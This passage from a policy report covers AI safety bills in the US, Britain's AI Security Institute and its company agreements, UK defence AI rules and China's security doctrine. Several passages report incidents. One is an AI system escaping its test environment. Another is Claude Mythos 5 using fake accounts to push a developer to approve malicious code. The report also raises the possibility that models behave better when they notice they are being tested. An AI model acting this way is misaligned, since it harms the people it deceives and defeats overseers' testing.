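The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Their main criticism is that although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028.

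None of these bills is law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Whether federal law will override state laws is also unsettled. A draft that Senate negotiators were discussing that month would override them, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

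### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

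Anthropic had a good reason to want a court involved, since the Commerce Department had shut down two of its models in June without publishing any evidence. But before anyone had used a model, officials would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft also gave the government less power to block dangerous models than Amodei had called for in June.

### Security arguments for safety duties

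Supporters of the federal bills have used security arguments too. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the July version of the FRONTIER Act, said innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Schiff named national security among the things AI was disrupting (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Jacobs mentioned national security alongside public safety and critical infrastructure when she announced the SAFE AI Act outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

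Recent accidents probably mattered more than rivalry with China. In the same statement, Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. Jacobs complained of models that "hack other companies' systems". Another July bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes that bill as a response to the same incident.

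Proposals for compulsory testing predate these events. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The accidents therefore explain the timing of the 2026 bills better than their contents. Security language may have made it easier for Republicans such as Houchin to support the bills, but Congress has not yet passed a safety requirement, so it is too early to say that such language enabled one.

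Talk of adversaries has also led to narrower proposals. In July, Schiff and the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced a bill to help AI companies share information about distillation by foreign adversaries, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). The bill could make American models harder to copy, which is a different problem from preventing a model from escaping its developer's control.

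### Would safety rules cost America its lead?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, takes the goal of national security seriously and asks whether deregulation serves it. Abiri thinks it does only if three assumptions hold, and he rejects all of them: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers down significantly, and that the lead is worth more than the protection lost.

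His evidence against a lasting American lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is good evidence that the lead is not permanent, but a small gap in test scores can still matter. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail by about seven months, which may be a large advantage if models are improving quickly.

Abiri's evidence that rules do little to slow innovation comes largely from environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But cars and power stations are a distant comparison, and how much an AI rule slows a company depends heavily on what it requires. Publishing a safety plan barely delays a model. A 30-day review before release takes up about a seventh of a seven-month lead, and the delays need not accumulate if the company works on its next model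 in the meantime. Testing before internal use could slow developers more, because they use each new model to help build the next one. The race argument is therefore strongest against the SAFE AI Act and very weak against SB 53.

Abiri argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons more likely. This argument is persuasive for dangers from American models, but less so for dangers from Chinese models, which American safety rules would not restrain.

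Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, question whether there is a race at all. They see no finish line in AI like the Moon landing that ended the space race. They also argue that a leader's progress helps its rivals catch up. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. If Chinese companies learn this much from American ones, a rule that slows the leader also slows its followers, so it reduces the lead less than it seems to.

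Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept some technological leads for decades, such as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but they argue that those leads depended on factories and manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than software. They also consider recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and a small lead could grow quickly. They doubt the lead would last, because technologies usually show diminishing returns and competitors could catch up once their own systems began improving themselves.

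This is the least secure part of their case. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. People who build these systems evidently take the possibility of rapid self-improvement seriously. It would make a lead more valuable but also mistakes more dangerous.

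Transformer doubts that China is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. China's main plan for AI across its economy does not mention AGI, and its government has not pooled the country's computing power to build it. Some American claims about China were also exaggerated. Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one of them later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch for government funding.

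These facts weaken the claim that Beijing is already in an all-out race, but plans can change, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. Transformer also discloses a possible bias, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, focuses on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic. The investigation shows that companies used the race argument widely and spent heavily to spread it. One political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million. The investigation does not show how many votes the argument changed.

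The best reply to these critics is that falling behind China would be unsafe. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". American rules do not bind Chinese developers, so if a Chinese company took the lead, Beijing would decide how carefully to test the most dangerous models. A government that believed this could reasonably accept some extra risk at home to stay ahead.

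Competition with China justifies dropping a safety rule only if the rule would make the United States lose its lead, and building a powerful system first doesn't protect the country if nobody can control it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants both tighter chip controls and a power to block dangerous American models. The Trump administration's decisions are hard to reconcile with the argument that the race requires fewer safety laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered his officials to fight state AI laws for the sake of the race and announced that Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. Selling Chinese developers that chip helps them far more directly than requiring American developers to publish their safety plans.

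## Britain's AI Security Institute and its agreements with AI companies

Britain has no law on the safety of frontier AI models and relies on companies to let a government body test them. That body began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with £100 million. That November, Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models for dangers to national security, safety and society. He also announced there that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI).

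The institute had ties to the security services from the start. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said at the time that its focus "from the start has been on security", as quoted in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, and the membership of the advisory board makes that claim plausible.

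### What the new name changed

Kyle gave two slightly different accounts of the change. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him as saying in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", but also that it would have a "renewed focus". Kyle (2025) then wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

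| Subject | Before February 2025 | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and hacking risks | Tested | Tested | Unchanged |
| Loss of human control over models | Tested | Tested, with more money for research | Kept and expanded |
| Bias and discrimination | Among the social harms it planned to test | Outside its focus | Dropped |
| Freedom of speech | Not prominent in its published work | Outside its focus | Ruled out |
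| Crime | No dedicated team | Criminal misuse team with the Home Office | Added |
| Defence | Advice from security officials | Partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory | Added |
| Legal power over companies | None | None | Unchanged |

Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would drop "bias, free speech and the risks of AI" to concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. The article was right about bias and free speech but wrong about the risks of AI. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle told MPs in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with both.

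Dropping the work on bias was a real but small loss. The institute had reported some early tests of racial bias in February 2024, but the results it published for five models that May covered chemistry and biology, hacking, the ability to act autonomously, and how easily users could get around safeguards. Because it has a limited number of testers, the institute has a reasonable case for leaving discrimination to other regulators, although those regulators do not get to examine models before release.

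American politics may explain the announcement's reference to free speech better than any change in the danger from AI. Three days before the announcement, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety. Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the summit's declaration. On the day of the renaming, Vance accused European governments, including Britain's, of suppressing free speech in a speech in Munich. A body called a safety institute that studied bias would have been easy for the new administration to attack. Kyle did not give this as a reason, and the timing alone cannot prove it.

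Critics on the other side worried about military use of AI. Silicon Republic's *UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus* (2025) reported that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to assess risks. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted this as a government turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that the models' vulnerability to cyberattack could endanger national security. But a partnership to assess risks does not put a model into military use, and a defence ministry planning to buy such models needs someone to look for those vulnerabilities.

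### Money, staff and research

The institute kept growing after it changed its name. It had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, when its budget was about £66 million. Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

The institute's spending on alignment is the best evidence that it kept doing safety research after dropping "safety" from its name in February 2025. That July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund with money from governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Alignment research isn't aimed at any particular adversary, so an institute that had narrowed its work to threats from spies and criminals would have had little reason to fund it.

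The AI Security Institute still studies some of AI's effects on society. Its featured work includes a study, published in *Science*, of what makes chatbots good at changing people's political opinions. Nearly 77,000 people took part. A government can describe this research as a security matter, since a hostile state might use a persuasive chatbot in an election, but it would have fitted the institute's old remit equally well.

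RUSI, the defence think tank, counts the renaming among the signs that governments are securitising frontier AI. It only partly fits the sense of the term used by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, because Kyle described AI in terms of threats but the institute received no exceptional power as a result. The institute cannot compel a company to do anything, which was also true before February 2025.

No published budget document establishes whether security language protected the institute's budget. Sunak had funded the institute generously when it had "safety" in its name, so it did not need the new label to get the money. The label may have helped it keep the money, because a Labour government looking for economic growth could defend spending on national security more easily than spending on something that sounded like regulation.

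### The agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The government announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute. It signed similar documents with OpenAI in July 2025 and with Google DeepMind that December. All three mainly concern economic growth and public services, and the institute's work is one part of each.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
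|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore how Claude could improve them | Look for uses in areas such as justice, defence and education | Explore a version of its Gemini model suited to England's school curriculum |
| Investment and science | Use AI for scientific research and share data on how AI affects the economy | Explore investment in data centres and expand its London office | Open an automated materials laboratory and give British scientists priority access to its scientific models |
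| Work with the institute | Continue research on capabilities and security risks | Exchange more technical information | Joint research, with access to the company's own models and data |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |

The public-service clauses commit both sides to look for uses of the company's products, and leave any purchase to the normal procurement process. The investment clauses are similar. The most common promise is to "explore", so a company that explores investing in a data centre and decides against it has met its commitment. The government offers help finding suitable projects and access to officials who know what public services need.

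The security clauses build on earlier arrangements. Sunak said in June 2023 that the same three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models. In practice, a company decides which version the testers get, when they get it and for how long. It may remove some safeguards so that the testers can measure what the underlying model can do. The institute reports its findings to the company, which decides whether to fix anything. Google DeepMind's research memorandum with the institute is the most specific of the agreements and includes joint work on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. None of the documents gives the institute a legal right to see a model before release.

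Putting sales and testing in the same document creates a conflict of interest. The government wants these companies to invest in Britain and supply its public services, but it also wants an honest opinion of whether their products are dangerous. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a result for commercial reasons, and it has published unflattering ones. The companies also have a reason to cooperate, because the testers find flaws that the companies can then fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

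People moving between government and industry add to the worry. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research, including on AI. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford does not run the institute, so the case bears more on trust in the government's dealings with Anthropic than on the institute's test results.

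### Testing Claude Mythos

The institute used this access to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in April 2026. It ran two kinds of test to measure the hacking abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict the model.

The institute first used "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could solve any of these a year earlier. The institute then tested Mythos on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

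Three successes in ten attempts is a small sample, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result does show that Mythos could carry out a long attack from beginning to end without help, which no model had done in this test before. It does not show that Mythos could break into a well-defended company, because the test network had no human defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

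The evaluation had no visible effect on the release, because Anthropic had announced its restrictions about a week before the institute published. But it let people outside the company check the claim that the model was too dangerous to sell widely, which Anthropic had a commercial interest in making because it also made the model seem impressive. The institute's wider tests also supported that claim. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) cited the institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is a little more than a fivefold increase each year, and the newest models were ahead of the trend.

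Testing can itself cause harm. During one of the institute's evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models had noticed that they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, a good result before release is weak evidence of how a model will behave afterwards.

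Narayan told Parliament that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access in the evaluation that went wrong. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published its findings, then tightened its limits on internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they run. It has disclosed more about this evaluation than the US government has about its own tests. Like the companies it examines, the institute had to learn that its tests needed stricter containment.

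### Seventeen days without new American models

Britain's access to new AI models turned out to depend on American consent in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this had never happened before with one of the company's models. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

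On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later refused to release the records of the US testing framework. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said the US reviewed the models first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy did not stop the institute from testing Claude Fable 5 before the model's release in June.

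Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had also gone on sale two days before the report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the institute as shut out of testing them. British users could therefore have had access to models that their government's testers had not examined in advance.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government was again letting American developers share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a softer American position on international safety work, but nobody has publicly explained the reversal. On 12 October the British government announced that the institute was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

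A security argument from Washington briefly crowded out a safety test in London. Renaming the institute as a security body did not protect it. The new name may even have suited the American argument, because a government that treats a model as a national security asset has a reason to keep it from foreign security agencies, including friendly ones.

The institute can test models with published weights without anyone's permission. Two recent Chinese models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testing such models gives the institute useful work that Washington cannot stop, but it usually gets them when everybody else does, and by then no one can withdraw them.

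### The promised law on frontier models

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which set out its programme, the government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but did not name a bill. In November Kyle said he would legislate in 2025 to make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and the institute independent of ministers.

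The AI bill never appeared. In February 2025, the month the institute was renamed, the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed legislation by at least another year. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs from three parties on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

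The reported reasons for the bill's delay were American pressure and investment, which explain the institute's new name about as well as they explain the delay. Ministers therefore may not have offered the institute in place of a law, though it probably made the delay easier to defend, because they could point to tests that were already taking place. The evidence for crowding out is weaker here than in the loss of access in September, even though the missing law matters more.

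The committee identified ten gaps. The institute has no legal right to see a model, companies have no duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to stop a release. The committee also wants controls on models used internally and independent checks of companies' safety claims. It points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

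A legal right of access would have limits too. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the simplest way to bind them would be to make testing a condition of selling in Britain. Such a rule could have covered Opus 5.5 in September, though Anthropic would then have faced opposite demands from two governments. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. A company might also respond by delaying the release of its models there.

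There is also a case for keeping the institute separate from any regulator. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. An engineer who would show a research partner an embarrassing flaw may call a lawyer before showing it to someone who can impose a fine. Parliament could avoid much of this problem by giving another body the power to demand access and leaving the institute to do the testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would have the institute rely less on early access, by helping to build a British industry of private testers and studying ways to verify what developers say about their systems. Both would be useful, but private testers also need the developer's permission.

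By October 2026 ministers were using security language to argue for new legal duties. Narayan called frontier AI "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power" and promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government will consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to address the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and systems that evade human control. If Parliament adopts such duties, they will be a good candidate for a case in which rhetoric enabled policy, although the summer's accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself gave ministers a reason to act regardless of the rhetoric. However, the bill is meant to protect essential services such as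 hospitals and power companies, so a reporting duty added to it might not bind AI developers and would not give the institute access to their models.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", beyond which it might improve itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). He also cited the AI Security Institute's warning that AI could advance faster than people can control it (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). A bill requiring companies to show their models to the institute has not yet reached Parliament.

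## British defence contracts, assurance rules and investment screening

Britain's armed forces have detailed rules for the AI they use and a growing budget for buying it. Much of the spending, and the language used to justify it, comes from the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the review in *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), whoever gets new technology "into warfighters' hands most quickly will win". The ministry also calls AI investment "a strategic necessity to outpace adversaries".

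This is race framing, but the rival is Russia rather than China, the usual rival in American rhetoric. In his foreword to the plan, the defence secretary, Dan Jarvis, wrote of growing Russian aggression and did not mention China.

Alongside the review, the Ministry of Defence promised more than £1 billion for a "Digital Targeting Web" (*UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*). The UK government also promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems and nearly £1 billion for laser and similar weapons (*Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*).

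The targeting web is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the army, navy and air force. For example, a drone might spot a missile launcher, software would send its position and a list of available weapons to a commander, and a ship or aircraft would fire. According to Janes, British forces tested a first version in Norway.

Fear of Russia helps explain why the defence budget is rising, but not every choice within it. The ministry points to what the technology can do, saying that the war in Ukraine has proved the value of fast data processing. It also scored each investment against five economic criteria agreed with the Treasury, and expects the plan to support nearly 60,000 more jobs.

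### Contracts and planned spending

| Item | Sum | Status in the published record |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8 billion | Planned for the four years to March 2030 |
| Networks and computing that support it | £5.5 billion | Planned for the same period |
| Four AI programmes, including a rapid delivery taskforce | £300 million | Planned for the same period |
| Palantir software | £240.6 million | Three-year agreement, December 2025 |
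| AI decision support for the army's ASGARD targeting project | £900 million | Framework with 26 suppliers |

Most of the money is still only planned. The four AI programmes account for about 0.1% of the £298 billion defence budget for the period, though larger projects such as autonomous ships and aircraft also include AI.

The best-documented purchase is from Palantir, an American data analytics company. In September 2025 the government announced a partnership that could give the company up to £750 million of defence work over five years. Some of its software would support the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, according to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*.

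The three-year agreement followed in December. According to TechRadar's *Palantir to continue UK Ministry of Defense work in new three-year deal*, the ministry used a defence and security exemption to avoid a competition. At 1:39 p.m. on 17 December, the Ministry of Defence published *UK5* (2025), a transparency notice, which tells other suppliers that a buyer intends to award a contract directly. The award notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025), appeared 14 minutes later.

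The ministry already depended on Palantir's software, which probably explains the direct award better than any new threat does. An earlier deal, described in ITPro's *MoD targets ‘integrated’ data-driven armed forces with £75m Palantir deal*, was worth less than a third as much as the new one. The notices describe the new agreement as covering licences and support for "live operational decision making", without mentioning tests or limits on use. The ministry's internal AI rules should still apply, but the notices don't show how officials rated the risks.

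The ASGARD framework spreads the work more widely. Half of its suppliers are small or medium-sized British companies, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). A framework sets the terms for later orders, so the £900 million is not money already spent.

The ministry is also speeding up its buying. Since April 2026 it has had a three-month route for buying software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. The ministry's new AI taskforce, called RAID, reports directly to the head of the armed forces and works in sprints of six to nine months. It has special "permissions and operating freedoms", which the plan does not define. Unlike the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, it has no stated power to waive testing requirements.

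### The sovereign model

On 8 June 2026 Cosine, a British AI company, announced Lumen Sovereign, a frontier model it plans to design with a coalition including BAE Systems and several banks. In *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026), Cosine promises "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure".

BAE Systems' technology director, Robert Merryweather, argued that a British model would keep advanced AI available in a crisis. The company's *Why the UK needs its own ‘Frontier’ AI model* (2026) also cites skilled jobs and leadership in responsible AI. These reasons predate the US order that shut down two Anthropic models on 12 June, so the order did not cause the project, though it strengthened the case for it.

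The coalition's commitments are modest. Its members signed memoranda of understanding to help shape the model's uses, security requirements and governance, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*. The government selected Cosine for support under its £500 million Sovereign AI programme. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes Lumen as a coding model planned for delivery in late 2026.

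A model built and hosted in Britain would be harder for Washington to switch off, but that alone would not make it safer, because it could still write faulty code or follow an attacker's instructions. Building it in Britain would help with safety because Parliament could impose duties on a British developer more easily than on an American one, and the AI Security Institute would not need Washington's consent to test the developer's models.

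### Screening the owners of AI companies

If a foreign company tried to buy Cosine, ministers could examine the deal under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The act lets them block a deal, undo it or attach conditions. Buyers need approval before they take more than 25% of a company doing specified work in certain sensitive fields, including AI. A deal completed without approval is void. Ministers can also review deals outside those fields.

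The definition of AI helps determine who must ask for approval. When the compulsory rules took effect in January 2022, they covered AI used to identify or track people, objects or events, as well as AI for advanced robotics and cybersecurity. An AI company doing none of this work could fall outside the duty to notify, though ministers could still call in its sale.

In July 2022 the government issued its first outright ban under the act, stopping the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, because the technology could help build military capabilities. The product was a sensor design, not an AI model, but the case shows that the act can apply to licences for the intellectual property on which AI systems depend, as well as to takeovers.

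Investment screening controls who owns or acquires a technology, but it does not generally require anyone to test a model or keep a person in control of it. Ministers could impose such a duty as a condition of approving a deal, but only on the companies involved. The act also would not normally cover a software purchase such as the Palantir agreement because, as a customer, the ministry gains no control over the company.

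### What JSP 936 requires

The Ministry of Defence sets out its main safety duties in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), an internal directive on AI. The public part is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers systems from targeting software to language models used in human resources, but excludes common office tools when the risk is low. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

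Project teams rate each use of AI by the likelihood and severity of possible harm. The organisation concerned, such as the army or navy, can approve uses with minor or moderate risks. Uses with major risks go to a department-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments. Those with critical risks go to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention.

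The rating depends on the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so a team that overestimates its safeguards may rate its system too low and avoid senior scrutiny.

The evidence must cover the conditions in which the system will operate, including unusual cases. Teams must also show that the system behaves safely outside those conditions. They must use separate data for training, testing and final verification, analyse security threats, and monitor the system in use. After an update, they must test old behaviour as well as new, because a model can lose abilities when it learns from new data.

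Each defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that people with suitable skills carry out these checks. The officer does not personally certify every system. Teams must name who is accountable for each use and show how people control it.

The directive calls for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, it does not require a person to approve every strike.

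### A targeting tool under the British rules

Suppose the British Army wants a tool that proposes rocket launchers as targets for an officer to approve, the example used earlier to compare the two American memoranda.

The team first defines where the tool will work, say on open farmland between April and October. It seeks legal advice and identifies everyone the tool could affect, including civilians near a target. The possible harm is severe because a wrong identification could kill people. The team argues that the officer would catch most mistakes, and rates the remaining risk as major, so a department-wide committee considers the project.

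But if a trial shows that officers receive 60 proposals an hour and approve nearly all of them, the safeguard is weaker than the team assumed, because one minute is too little time to check a proposal carefully. The team may have to raise the rating to critical, which would send the decision to the second permanent under secretary.

A separate group then tests the tool on images the developers have not used, including some of farm lorries that look like launchers and some with snow, which is outside the planned conditions. The tool does not have to recognise launchers in snow, but it must fail safely, perhaps by warning the officer that its results are unreliable. The team can also compare the tool with the analysts it would replace, because the directive allows the team to argue that the new system is no riskier than the old one.

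The army names the officer as responsible for approving strikes and another person as responsible for the training data. To keep using the tool in November, the unit must first test it for winter conditions. If the tool starts marking ambulances as launchers, the army must stop using it until the right people have reviewed it.

These duties are more specific than those in Trump's 2026 memorandum and closer to Biden's minimum practices, especially in requiring a separate team to verify the system.

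### Whether the ministry follows the directive

The directive took effect before the ministry was ready for it. Its cover note calls many of the requirements an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot meet them to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The directive also permits "tailoring", which lets a team depart from a requirement after assessing the extra risk. Some flexibility makes sense for so many different systems, but it means teams do not always have to meet a requirement worded as a "must".

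The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is the fullest public account of compliance. The ministry found that its work on responsible AI was at a "formative stage". Seventeen organisations had appointed senior officers, and more than half had introduced ethics guidance and training. In their statements, all the officers reported a shortage of qualified people, and some organisations wanted more consistent contract terms.

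In this self-assessment, the ministry concluded that oversight matched the amount of AI in use, but it did not name any system that had been rejected, delayed or withdrawn under the directive. Its account is most believable where it admits problems, because it had little reason to exaggerate them.

Parliament's Defence Committee found in a 2025 inquiry, cited by CSIS, that AI experts had limited influence on buying decisions. In the CSIS brief, Di Cooke also found that the ministry had not turned the directive's monitoring duties into concrete contract terms. A supplier could deliver a tool that passes every test but have no funded obligation to check it six months later.

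Cooke wants contracts to pay for monitoring and to specify what triggers retraining. She also wants suppliers to deposit copies of their models with a neutral third party and give notice before withdrawing a service. These terms would address the Pentagon's fear that a supplier might cut off a model during a war, without requiring the supplier to drop its limits on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

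The ministry has started to build better testing tools. Its AI Model Arena, which compares models on defence tasks, went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. CSIS supports the project but notes that it lacks permanent funding and has no set way of passing its results to the people who monitor a system after purchase.

### How firm the duties are

On paper, Britain sets firmer AI safety duties for defence than for frontier developers, who cooperate with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. JSP 936 requires military teams to test their systems and stop using dangerous ones. Because it is a policy rather than a statute, the ministry can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament, and it binds suppliers only through their contracts. The 2026 investment plan already promises new policy frameworks for dependable and responsible AI.

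The directive is at most a weak case of enabling. The ministry justifies it partly by the need for a military edge, but also by public concern and the armed forces' existing safety rules. The last two might have led to similar duties without talk of adversaries. There is no public evidence that the review's demand for speed has prevented a test, but a three-month purchase may leave too little time for testing, particularly when qualified testers are scarce.

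Secrecy makes such a failure hard to detect. The toolkit that teams use to assess ethical risks is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a defence AI ethics project, so outsiders cannot check how a team reached its rating. The ministry has good reasons to hide a targeting tool's weaknesses from Russia, but it could still publish how many systems received each risk rating, how many departed from a compulsory requirement and how many it withdrew, without identifying any of them.

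## China's state-security doctrine, model release rules and talks with Washington

Since 2023, China has required companies to assess most public chatbots and file them with the state before launch. This gives Chinese officials a legal right to see models before release that British officials do not have. The requirement grew out of a security doctrine much broader than the American or British idea of national security, and the assessment mainly covers the content of a model's output.

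### The holistic view of national security

Xi Jinping set out the "holistic view of national security" in April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Communist Party body that he chairs. He named eleven fields of security, including military, nuclear, cultural, technological and ecological security, and called political security the foundation. Political security means protecting the party's rule and the socialist system. The National Security Law of 2015 put the doctrine into statute. Its definition of national security covers the state's political power, its sovereignty, the people's welfare and economic development.

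China's state-security doctrine treats online rumours, enemy missiles and chip shortages as security problems that officials should manage together. This makes securitisation hard to identify there, because security reviews are a routine part of administration rather than an exceptional measure.

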